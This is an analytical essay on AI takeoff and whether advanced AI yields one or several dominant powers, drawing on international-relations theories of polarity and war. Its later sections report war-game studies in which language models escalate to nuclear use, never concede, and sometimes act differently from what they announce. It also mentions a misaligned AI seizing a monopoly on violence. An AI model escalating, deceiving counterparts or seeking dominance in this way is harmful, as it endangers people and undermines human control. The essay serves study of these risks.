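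Bostrom thinks the shape of the takeoff matters too. He imagines a project that has a six-month lead and needs a year to get from human-level AI to a strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival's AI is doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

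In the simple model, the rival is better off than that, because a finished defence works against any attacker, however superior. This seems unrealistic. In most economic models of conflict, the chance of victory depends on how many resources each side brings, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter again if their model did the same.

### How far apart are the leaders now?

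According to Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of each other on the relevant trends for the couple of years before June 2026. Cotra also describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable.

In the lag-attack-defence model, a lead of a few months is long. With a lag of 90 days, several poles survive only if an attack takes longer than 90 days plus the time needed for defence. Present leads therefore favour many poles if a full attack would take the leading AI a year, but a single pole if it would take a fortnight.

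The relevant lag depends on who the contenders are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the small gaps between them don't measure how far behind China is. One of Cotra's readers thinks the US government would more likely partly or fully take over the companies. In that case, the gaps between American companies would hardly affect the number of poles, and the gap between the United States and China would matter much more.

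Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far rivals can fall behind the leader, because a rival with enough computing power can start from the best of them. This limit lasts only while developers keep publishing strong models, and a company that expected to dominate would have little reason to publish its own.

### How a lead of months could grow

Cotra expects that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months will mean a much larger difference in ability. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

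The same lead in time can mean a small or a very large lead in ability, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and some measure of ability doubles at regular intervals. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

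In the lag-attack-defence model, faster AIs would also shift the balance towards whichever project started first, even if both sides sped up equally. In the second case above, the lag was 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3. If both AIs could plan and act twice as fast, an attack would take 15 days and a defence 1.5. The lag would still be 15 days, because it depends on when the projects started. The attack would now take less time than the lag and defence together (15 days against 16.5), so the first AI would win.

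Slowing down both attack and defence can have the opposite effect, making it harder for the first AI to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively think a multipolar outcome would be safer for humans, give an example in which an attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the second AI is 51 days behind the first. The first AI's attack is ready one day before the second AI's defence. If restrictions on computing power and other resources made both take 50% longer, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126. Plan A in *AI 2040* might have a similar effect, since it limits how fast anyone can use AI to improve AI.

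Cotra says people already need AI to find and fix software flaws before other people's AI exploits them, and she expects a similar need in policing, finance and defence. If one company's AI became vastly better than the rest, she thinks the only adequate protection against it might be the same AI. A government that bought it would depend on the company for its security. The company might instead keep the AI private and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

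She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead would gain a vast lead, depending on how quickly AI research accelerates. She makes a weaker case that it would gain military power, which she calls plausible. Keeping several companies level would prevent such a lead, but she points out that this would be hard to arrange and that a close race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Selling internal models would let competitors use the leader's best AI for their own research and defence, which would shorten its effective lead.

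### Better AI and national power

Cotra argues that better AI would lead to power over governments, but analysts disagree about how directly. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which examines what superpowers and middle powers would do without international cooperation, treats access to AI as the overwhelmingly decisive factor, which would mean that whoever leads in AI eventually leads in everything else.

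*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, is more cautious. It sets out ways the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence with the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). On this view, a country can build AGI and still fail to dominate.

There are good reasons for that caution. An AI that designs a better missile doesn't supply the factory, metal or electricity needed to make it. Better weapons don't always win limited wars, because the side with worse weapons may be willing to spend more and suffer longer. And a state that already has nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even if its AI is years out of date.

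In the lag-attack-defence model, such obstacles lengthen the attack time. Disabling a rival's data centres by hacking might take days. Disarming a nuclear power would require finding and stopping its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, and building the weapons to do that might take years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based their picture of conflict on computer security and doubt that the model suits a struggle between AIs and humanity, which they expect to look more like conventional war. The same doubt applies whenever a state backs the second AI. A high probability that one AI could disable another therefore doesn't imply an equally high probability that one actor could overrule China or the United States.

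A leader could also pull away without attacking anyone. A report by RAND, the American research organisation, introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a scenario in which a country uses better AI throughout its economy, earns more, and invests the proceeds in still better AI, so its lead keeps growing. Plan A confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones because of this risk.

This route is slow enough for others to respond by copying the technology, stealing it, buying access to it, or withholding materials that the leader needs. It could still leave one dominant power if the leader's economy eventually paid for weapons that cancelled the other side's nuclear deterrent.

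### Coalitions against the leader

Rivals can act together against the leader, which is part of the AI researcher Beren Millidge's case for a multipolar future. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts monotheism, in which a single AI controls everything, with polytheism, in which several AIs reach a more or less stable balance. Millidge describes his discussion of these futures as highly speculative.

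According to an abstract of the essay, Millidge thinks several AI powers are more likely than one dominant one. If one AI threatens to dominate, the others share an interest in combining against it, as states have often done against a would-be hegemon. He also expects the leader to struggle to get far enough ahead, because current leads are narrow, hardware takes time to build, and each gain in intelligence may bring a smaller improvement than the last. A self-improving AI would then progress too slowly to pull far ahead before its rivals caught up.

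Millidge and Cotra therefore agree that present leads are small but disagree about what happens next. In the doubling example, Cotra thinks ability could double many times during a lead of a few months, while Millidge thinks it would double too slowly for that. Present leads alone can't settle this, because a three-month lead is compatible with both futures, but evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research would help.

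The coalition argument also depends on how resources are distributed. In *AI 2040*, the United States would have the largest share of computing power and robots, but the others together would have 65%. If one actor had 80%, the others could lose even if they all combined.

A coalition's members also have to notice the threat, trust each other enough to share what they have, and act before the leader does. A secret project gives them no warning, and a leader can offer some of them a good deal to stay out. Coalitions are therefore better protection against the slow economic route than against a sudden attack. The prospect of a coalition would still give the AIs in the lag-attack-defence model more reason not to attack, because it makes the consequences of failure worse.

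### Would several poles last?

Even if several powers survive the first few years, that doesn't guarantee that several will remain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a single round of attack and defence, but a power that survives one round may face another.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a stable multipolar world among the possible results. But the paper also argues that a period of dramatic change in countries' relative power can't last long, which limits how such a world could arise. A group that gains a decisive strategic advantage is likely to use it to secure its influence over the future, and it is implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage one after another without any of them doing so.

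David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, goes further, arguing in 2026 that a single military power is likely to emerge within our lifetimes. Otherwise, he argues, hostile great powers would have to keep building better AIs and pointing missiles at each other forever, even as they spread into space. Either none could ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that did would have to choose not to. He considers this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. He is less sure about the timing than about the eventual outcome.

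Part of this argument is that even a small constant risk of one power becoming dominant makes that outcome almost certain over a long enough time. If there is a 10% chance in each decade that one power gains a decisive lead and uses it, the chance that this has happened is about 41% after fifty years and 88% after two hundred.

A single pole would not necessarily last. Suppose that in each decade a multipolar world has a 10% chance of becoming unipolar, and a unipolar world has a 5% chance of breaking up. In the long run, the world would be unipolar about two-thirds of the time. Matolcsi's conclusion therefore requires a ruler that almost never loses power. AI might make that possible through surveillance and weapons that never change sides, but this is a further claim, and no past empire is evidence for it.

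His definition of a single pole is also broad. He means something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, which could leave countries sovereign in everything except military matters and the building of more powerful AI. A victorious country could hold this monopoly, but so could a misaligned AI or a coalition formed by treaty. In discussing an indefinite halt to AI, he even includes a future in which countries become so friendly that war between great powers is as unthinkable as war between France and Germany is now. By the definition used here, that world would still be multipolar, because its countries would remain separate actors, as France and Germany have. It is an alternative to both endless hostility and a single ruler.

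Richard Ngo, who criticized Plan A for mixing goals with forecasts, suspects that a single dominant power seems natural partly because central solutions are easier to imagine. It is easier to picture one ruler carrying out one plan than an order emerging from thousands of bargains, which is how most economies work. His suspicion fits *AI 2027*, where both endings have a single dominant power. But even if he is right about why people expect this outcome, they could still be correct to expect it.

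Both sides cite history. A commenter on one of Ngo's posts observed that balances between several powers have lasted a long time among states since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Matolcsi replied that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the time, while the same territory now has about seven, nearly all in the European Union and NATO.

The decline from 300 to seven is weaker evidence for a single world power than it appears. Most of those 300 states were never poles, because their larger neighbours could overrule them. The number of states worldwide has also risen since 1945 as the European empires broke up, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 to 193. Three and a half centuries of mergers in central Europe did not produce a single ruler even for Europe.

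### Bertrand Russell's forecast

People have expected a single world power before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell forecast that, barring something unforeseen, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: humanity would die out, a catastrophe would destroy much of the population, or the world would unite under one government. None happened. One of Matolcsi's readers asked him why his own forecast should do better.

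Matolcsi first defended Russell's forecast as overconfident but not foolish, putting the real chance of a nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 at about 50%. He thought Russell had expected technology to keep accelerating, as it had since Russell's childhood in the 1870s. Instead, military technology slowed down. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had a reliable way to intercept the missiles that carried them. Matolcsi expects AI to end this slowdown.

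The reader was not persuaded, because Russell had expected an atomic war as soon as the Soviet Union had a large stock of bombs, even without further inventions. Economists also usually date the slowdown in technology to the 1970s, too late to explain the peace of the 1950s and 1960s. The reader gave more weight to the fact that nuclear weapons are much easier to use than to stop, and to a kind of cooperation that Russell hadn't foreseen. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences.

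Matolcsi then agreed that Russell had been quite wrong. He said politicians on both sides had talked about nuclear war as winnable and largely stopped once they understood that both sides would lose. He still thought this depended on the lack of a working defence.

Another participant thought Russell had been closer to the truth than he seemed, because the United States had no serious rival in 2000. Matolcsi disagreed, because China already had nuclear weapons and an American attack on it might have alarmed Russia into using its own. He also thinks the world has become much less unipolar since then. That change supports his view that American predominance was weaker than the power he expects, but it is also a recent example of a leading state losing some of its lead.

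The disagreement about Russell makes missile defence especially important to the AI forecast. If nuclear peace lasted because nobody could stop the missiles, an AI that gave one country a reliable defence would remove the main obstacle to that country's dominance. If the peace lasted partly because governments learned restraint, they might limit such a defence by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, but they would have to agree before one of them had it working.

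## Do more great powers mean more war?

American and Soviet troops never fought each other in a major war. Nuclear weapons are the usual explanation, but some political scientists think it also helped that there were only two great powers. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether the world is most peaceful with one, two or many great powers. Their theories and statistics are the closest evidence we have about rivalry between AI powers.

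Scholars don't all mean the same thing by a "stable" world. In his 1964 essay *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz meant one that lasts and adjusts peacefully. By 1979, in *Theory of International Politics*, he meant only that it lasts. According to Monteiro, he later said he had been wrong to mix peace with stability. Karl Deutsch and David Singer used a stricter definition, quoted in a blog summary of their work, *Deutsch and Singer* (2008): a stable system keeps its essential characteristics, no nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. By that definition, a world that came under a single ruler would not be stable, even if the change were peaceful.

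### Two poles or many

Waltz thought a system with two great powers was the most stable, because each knows who its main opponent is. Waltz (2000) argues that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that governments struggle to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. A state that expects to fight one opponent may therefore have to fight several.

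Alliances add to the danger, because a power that needs its allies to survive can't easily restrain them. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) gives the example of 1914. Germany felt surrounded and had one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so it promised support in the dispute with Serbia. Austria-Hungary then refused a Serbian reply that gave in to its demands. Russia mobilised, Germany put its war plan into action, and most of Europe was soon at war. In 1956, by contrast, the United States made Britain and France back down after they attacked Egypt to seize the Suez Canal. It could do so because its survival didn't depend on them.

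In the same year as Waltz's essay, Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*: more great powers make war less likely. When there are only two camps, they oppose each other in every dispute, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on the next. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for example, were on opposite sides of the war in Yemen in the 1960s but shared a hostility to Israel.

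Their other argument is that a spiralling arms race is less likely when a government has nine rivals instead of one, because it has less attention for each. A government with a single rival watches it closely and answers each new weapon with one of its own. Waltz agreed that more powers would divide a government's attention, but he expected distracted governments to make more mistakes.

Wayman adds that shifting alliances can make conflicts worse. A power under pressure on one issue may stir up a second issue to split its opponents. He thinks the Soviet Union did this when it won friends in the Arab world by arming states against Israel.

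### Counting the pairs

The simplest argument that more poles mean more war is that they create more pairs of possible enemies. With *n* poles, the number of pairs is

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Two poles form one pair, five form 10, and ten form 45. If every pair were equally likely to go to war regardless of the number of poles, a world with ten poles would have 45 times as many wars between them as a world with two.

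But Deutsch and Singer's argument implies that the risk for each pair should fall as poles spread their attention over more rivals. Suppose each pole divides its attention equally among its rivals. The last three columns below show the expected number of wars between poles under different assumptions about the risk for each pair, with a two-pole world set to 1.

| Poles | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Risk stays the same | Risk falls in line with attention | Risk falls with the square of attention |
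|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 11% | 45 | 5 | 0.6 |

The last column would apply if war required both sides to be preoccupied with each other, so that halving each side's attention cut their risk of war to a quarter. More poles would then mean fewer wars. If Waltz is right about miscalculation, the risk for each pair might instead rise, and the total would grow faster than the number of pairs.

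Many pairs also have no quarrel. Wayman points out that war between Canada and the United States is unthinkable. Alliances can draw other pairs into a single conflict, making wars fewer but much larger. We can therefore use the number of pairs to work out how many wars are possible, but not how many to expect or how bad they would be.

### One pole

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American predominance after the Soviet collapse would be lasting and peaceful. Many scholars at the time expected other powers to rise soon and balance the United States. Wohlforth reasoned that no state would start a contest for leadership because none could hope to win it. The United States also had the means and motive to calm quarrels between other powers, and once it took a side, everyone would know who was going to win. He thought the main danger was that the United States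 would withdraw from world affairs.

Monteiro agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. But he expects the leading state to fight weaker states if it stays involved in the world, and other states to fight each other if it withdraws.

When there is only one great power, wars can start because weak states have nobody else to protect them. With several great powers, a small state threatened by one can turn to another. With only one, most small states accept its wishes, but a few have a hostile neighbour that it supports, or don't trust it to leave them alone. These states have to defend themselves, and the surest way is to acquire nuclear weapons. The leading state wants to prevent this because it couldn't safely threaten a state that had them. The small state would probably lose a war, but it would certainly lose what it wants by giving in, so it may resist.

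War can also begin when a small state misjudges what the leading power will tolerate. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would not oppose it. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999 and found that Russia would not rescue it.

India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. As of 2011, it was the only war Monteiro knew of between states strong enough to deter the United States. It began while American forces were busy in Kosovo, as his theory would predict. But Pakistan had been planning such an operation for years, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

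Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) concludes that the United States could keep its lead for a long time, but that doing so would involve frequent wars. Terhalle's *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* (2011) argues instead that a unipolar world is more peaceful than theorists predict. Terhalle thinks the mechanisms that draw states together in disputes are no longer adversarial, whereas Monteiro assumes they are.

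### America's years at war

Monteiro supports his case by counting wars between states since 1816, using the Correlates of War dataset, which lists wars and their participants. He measures war in great-power years, meaning one great power in one year. The last row below is calculated from his counts.

| | Many poles, 1816–1945 | Two poles, 1946–1989 | One pole, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
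| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years, a far higher share than for great powers in either earlier period. Monteiro draws the modest and justified conclusion that these figures give no evidence that a world with one pole is peaceful.

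The figures don't show that a world with one great power has the most war. The fourth row gives the chance, for each great power, that a war involving it would break out in a given year, although Monteiro describes it as the chance of a war involving any great power. There were about six great powers at a time between 1816 and 1945, so wars involving a great power were most common per calendar year with many poles, at about one every four years, against one every five or six under American predominance. Such wars were least common with two poles by either measure.

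The 59% also depends heavily on one decade. By Monteiro's dates, the United States fought in 1991, in 1999 and in every year from 2001 to 2011. If the count had stopped at the end of 2000, it would have shown war in two of eleven years, or 18%, the same as for periods with many poles. The long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq followed a terrorist attack, and another president might have responded differently.

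The count also doesn't measure how destructive the wars were. The period with many poles includes both world wars, whereas the American wars after 1989 were far smaller. Monteiro acknowledges that recent wars may have been less lethal but finds it hard to tell how much polarity contributed. The United States also built armed forces designed to keep casualties low.

### Strength and alliances

Wayman thinks Waltz and his opponents were partly talking about different things. Waltz was describing how strength is distributed, while Deutsch and Singer were describing who sides with whom. The Second World War involved several strong powers, but nearly all the important states in the European conflict belonged to one of two hostile camps. By the early 1970s, Europe had two dominant powers but looser alliances.

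He tests the effects of strength and alliances separately for 1815 to 1965. At roughly five-year intervals in that period, he measures how each was arranged among the major powers and compares it with the wars of the next five years. He counts strength as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' total capabilities. For alliances, he counts each bloc and each unattached power as one pole, then divides the number of poles by the number of major powers.

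The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Strength was spread among several powers 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The wars differed much more in size. Three-quarters of those that began when several powers shared the strength were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began when two powers held most of the strength were small.

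The results for alliances depend on the century. Less war tended to follow a loosening of alliances in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48), as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war tended to follow it in the nineteenth (0.31). Wayman suspects that rising hostility explains the nineteenth-century result, because states expecting trouble might have left their blocs to keep their options open. He had no measure of hostility to test this. The stronger correlation accounts for only about 23% of the variation in war.

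If Wayman's explanation is right, the safest arrangement is two dominant powers with loose, overlapping alliances. He therefore advises against spreading weapons technology that would create more great powers. That counts against the wide spread of advanced AI in Plan A. But Plan A also relies on inspections and agreed limits, and Wayman's data can't show whether those would make a larger number of powers safe.

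Other researchers got different answers from similar data. Wayman reports that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found more war in the twentieth century when there were more pairs of poles (correlation 0.32), and especially when the number of pairs had been rising (0.52). Michael Haas concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich found evidence that the number of independent actors may not matter much.

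Much of this disagreement comes from what each researcher counts. Bueno de Mesquita counts alliance clusters among all states. For 1960, his method treats Finland and Mongolia as a cluster, which raises the number of clusters from 10 to 11 and pairs of clusters from 45 to 55. This small cluster affects the total as much as NATO does. The 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades by his measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

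### Why the evidence is thin

Monteiro's 791 great-power years provide less evidence than 791 independent observations would, because one world war puts several countries at war for several years. If the number of poles in the whole system is what matters, his table compares just three periods, and he says the American period is too short to test his theory.

Nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as bipolarity, which Monteiro dates from 1946. Waltz himself attributes the Cold War peace partly to bipolarity and partly to each superpower's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. We therefore can't tell from the absence of a third world war how much bipolarity contributed.

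Wayman found that wars in the nineteenth century, before nuclear weapons, were also smaller when two states held most of the strength. This is slight evidence that bipolarity itself limits the size of wars, but his test for bipolarity is loose. About 100 of his 150 years pass it, and roughly 80 of those fall before 1946, in a period that Monteiro treats as entirely multipolar.

Researchers also disagree about which states were great powers during the Cold War. Monteiro counts two from 1946 to 1989, while Wayman counts five in 1965. The Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, was a war between great powers only if China was already one in 1950. Otherwise it was a superpower's war against weaker states.

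The United States and the eight other nuclear powers all counted as poles in 2011 under the broader definition used here. Of the 36 pairs these nine poles form, Monteiro found only one, India and Pakistan, that had gone to war since the Cold War. This is encouraging for a world of many poles, but nuclear weapons may be the reason for so few wars.

### Would the findings apply to AI powers?

These theories assume that human leaders make the decisions, and AI could weaken the main argument on each side. Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on officials being able to follow only a few rivals closely. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself could assign a full staff to each rival, so having more rivals would no longer slow an arms race. Those copies might also reduce the miscalculation that Waltz feared, unless rivals used AI equally well to hide their strength.

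The theories also assume that power shifts slowly. Monteiro treats the leading state's advantage over other major powers as fixed and leaves out how a world with one pole begins or ends. Wayman's measurements are about five years apart. If a lead of a few months in AI could become overwhelming, as Cotra thinks possible, the number of poles could change several times between two measurements. Governments might not have time to form the alliances these theories rely on, and bargaining theories of war treat rapid shifts in power as dangerous in themselves.

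For great powers to stay cautious, conquest also has to remain difficult and dangerous. The superpowers avoided war partly because neither could escape retaliation, and Monteiro calls conquering territory a daunting task in an age of nationalism. If an AI could disarm a rival in days with few losses, the past caution of great powers would be a poor guide to how they would act.

Monteiro's account of wars against weaker states might hold up better if the leading AI power still couldn't overrule everyone. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after the United States began overthrowing hostile governments in 2001. A weak state with no other power to protect it from a dominant AI power would have a similar reason to seek powerful AI of its own, and the dominant power would have a similar reason to stop it.

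## How would AI change the causes of war?

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon identifies two main obstacles that stop rational leaders from doing this, and AI could affect both.

### Why there is usually a deal

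Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, war is worth

60% × 100 − 10 = 50 to A

40% × 100 − 10 = 30 to B

A should accept any share above 50. B should accept any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 20 here, is the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

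The argument assumes that leaders don't take risks for their own sake and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. Some things, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide, but Fearon thinks states can usually still reach a deal by paying each other or by linking one dispute to another.

One obstacle to a deal is that each side has information it can't credibly share. Suppose B has secretly improved its army and thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, while A still thinks its own chance is 60%. B now wants at least 55 and A wants at least 50, but there is only 100 to divide. B could tell A about the improvement, but states gain by exaggerating their strength in negotiations, so A has little reason to believe it.

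Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better spies and knew how much its recent reforms had improved its army. But the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare.

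The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. This can cause war even if neither side has secrets.

### When one side is about to become stronger

Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 100 now and 300 later. A's chance of winning a war is 50% now and will be 90% later. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If B fights now, it can expect

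50% × 400 − 10 = 190

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 now. Later, fighting would be worth only 10% × 300 − 10 = 20 to B, so A can offer it 20 and B will have to accept. B gets at most 120 by waiting, so it fights.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 190 | 190 |
| B waits, and A later uses its strength | 280 | 120 |
| An equal split that nobody can break | 200 | 200 |

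Both would prefer the equal split to war. But B can foresee that A would later gain by breaking its promise, since A would receive 150 under the split and could expect 90% × 300 − 10 = 260 from a war.

A's intentions hardly matter here. Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later.

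The speed of the change matters too. Suppose the later 300 is split into three years worth 100 each, and A's chance of winning rises in steps from 50% to 63%, 77% and finally 90%. Fighting now is still worth 190 to B. But if B waits a year, it can get up to 100 now and keep the option of a war the next year worth 37% × 300 − 10 = 101, for a total of up to 201. A can therefore offer B enough to keep the peace, and the same is true in each later year. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that can lead to war.

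German leaders faced something like B's choice in 1914, because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it alone caused the First World War, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

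### How AI could make deals harder

AI could cause sudden shifts in power. If Cotra is right that small leads could grow quickly, a state slightly behind may have only a few months in which it could still win a war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that the leading country in AI might gain. New drones or cyberweapons might let it subdue its rivals without removing their nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could remove the deterrent as well, for example by locating every missile submarine or intercepting every missile. They think some governments might attack a rival's data centres to prevent this.

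Governments with a motive for preventive war don't always start one. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

A government might attack because it believes, even wrongly, that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with superintelligence will gain such an advantage. If two rival governments believed this, each would see the other's success as the end of its own independence. A government that expected its rival to lose control of a superintelligence would have a different reason to attack, and a promised share of the profits wouldn't reassure it.

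Rapid economic growth could make the commitment problem worse, because it raises the value of the future relative to anything A can offer today. If the later prize in the example were worth 1,000 instead of 300, B could expect 540 from fighting now and only 190 from waiting.

AI also makes strength harder to observe. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, but they can't show how capable the model inside a data centre is. A state can't easily prove that it has a powerful hacking tool without revealing the flaws the tool exploits, which its rival could then fix. Japan faced a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Secrecy might also lead a government to attack because it wrongly suspects that a rival has made a breakthrough.

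A large advantage from striking first can eliminate the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A can expect 65 from attacking first, so it wants at least that much. B can expect 45 from attacking first, which leaves at most 55 for A, so no split satisfies both. If A's chances were 65% and 55% instead, both sides would accept any split that gave A between 55 and 65.

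Fearon doubts that such extreme first-strike advantages explain past wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet their countries had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal. AI could produce the extreme case if it let states disable each other faster than they could defend themselves. But Fearon also says that weapons that make total victory or defeat more likely can make states more cautious if they care mainly about survival.

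Robots might reduce the losses from war by putting fewer soldiers at risk. If each side's costs in the first example fell from 10 to 2, the bargaining range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–62. There would then be no deal both sides would accept if they overestimated their chances of winning by a combined five percentage points. But a war fought entirely by machines could still be ruinous if it destroyed cities, power stations and chip factories.

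Finally, AI might leave states little time to bargain. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cites James Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. Payne also cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. That could deter an attack, but if both sides automated their responses, neither might be able to stop a war that began by mistake.

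### Language models in simulated crises

Fearon assumes that leaders will make a concession if war would be worse for them. Payne's experiment gives some idea of whether current AI models would do the same.

He had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

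In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every time against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. Because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

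In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as B does in the example above. But the scenario told the rising side that the opportunity might not come again, so these games are weak evidence that models would reach this conclusion unprompted.

The results also depend on the game's rules, which rewarded aggression more than a real crisis would. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, whereas a country that launched an all-out nuclear attack in a real crisis could expect retaliation.

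One rule also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by escalating lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. Payne explains this in his text, but *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that his charts mix accidents with the models' own choices.

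Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed. The experiment also had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

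*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes calmer AI simulations, in which nuclear use usually stays limited and stalemates are more common than decisive victories. All of Payne's games had a winner, which may be partly due to his rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that asked eight models for advice instead of having them play against each other. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the wording and the country being advised, and ran each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended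 no escalation more often than any other model.

These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's experiment involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of involving nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear use, which is still less than half of Payne's 95%.

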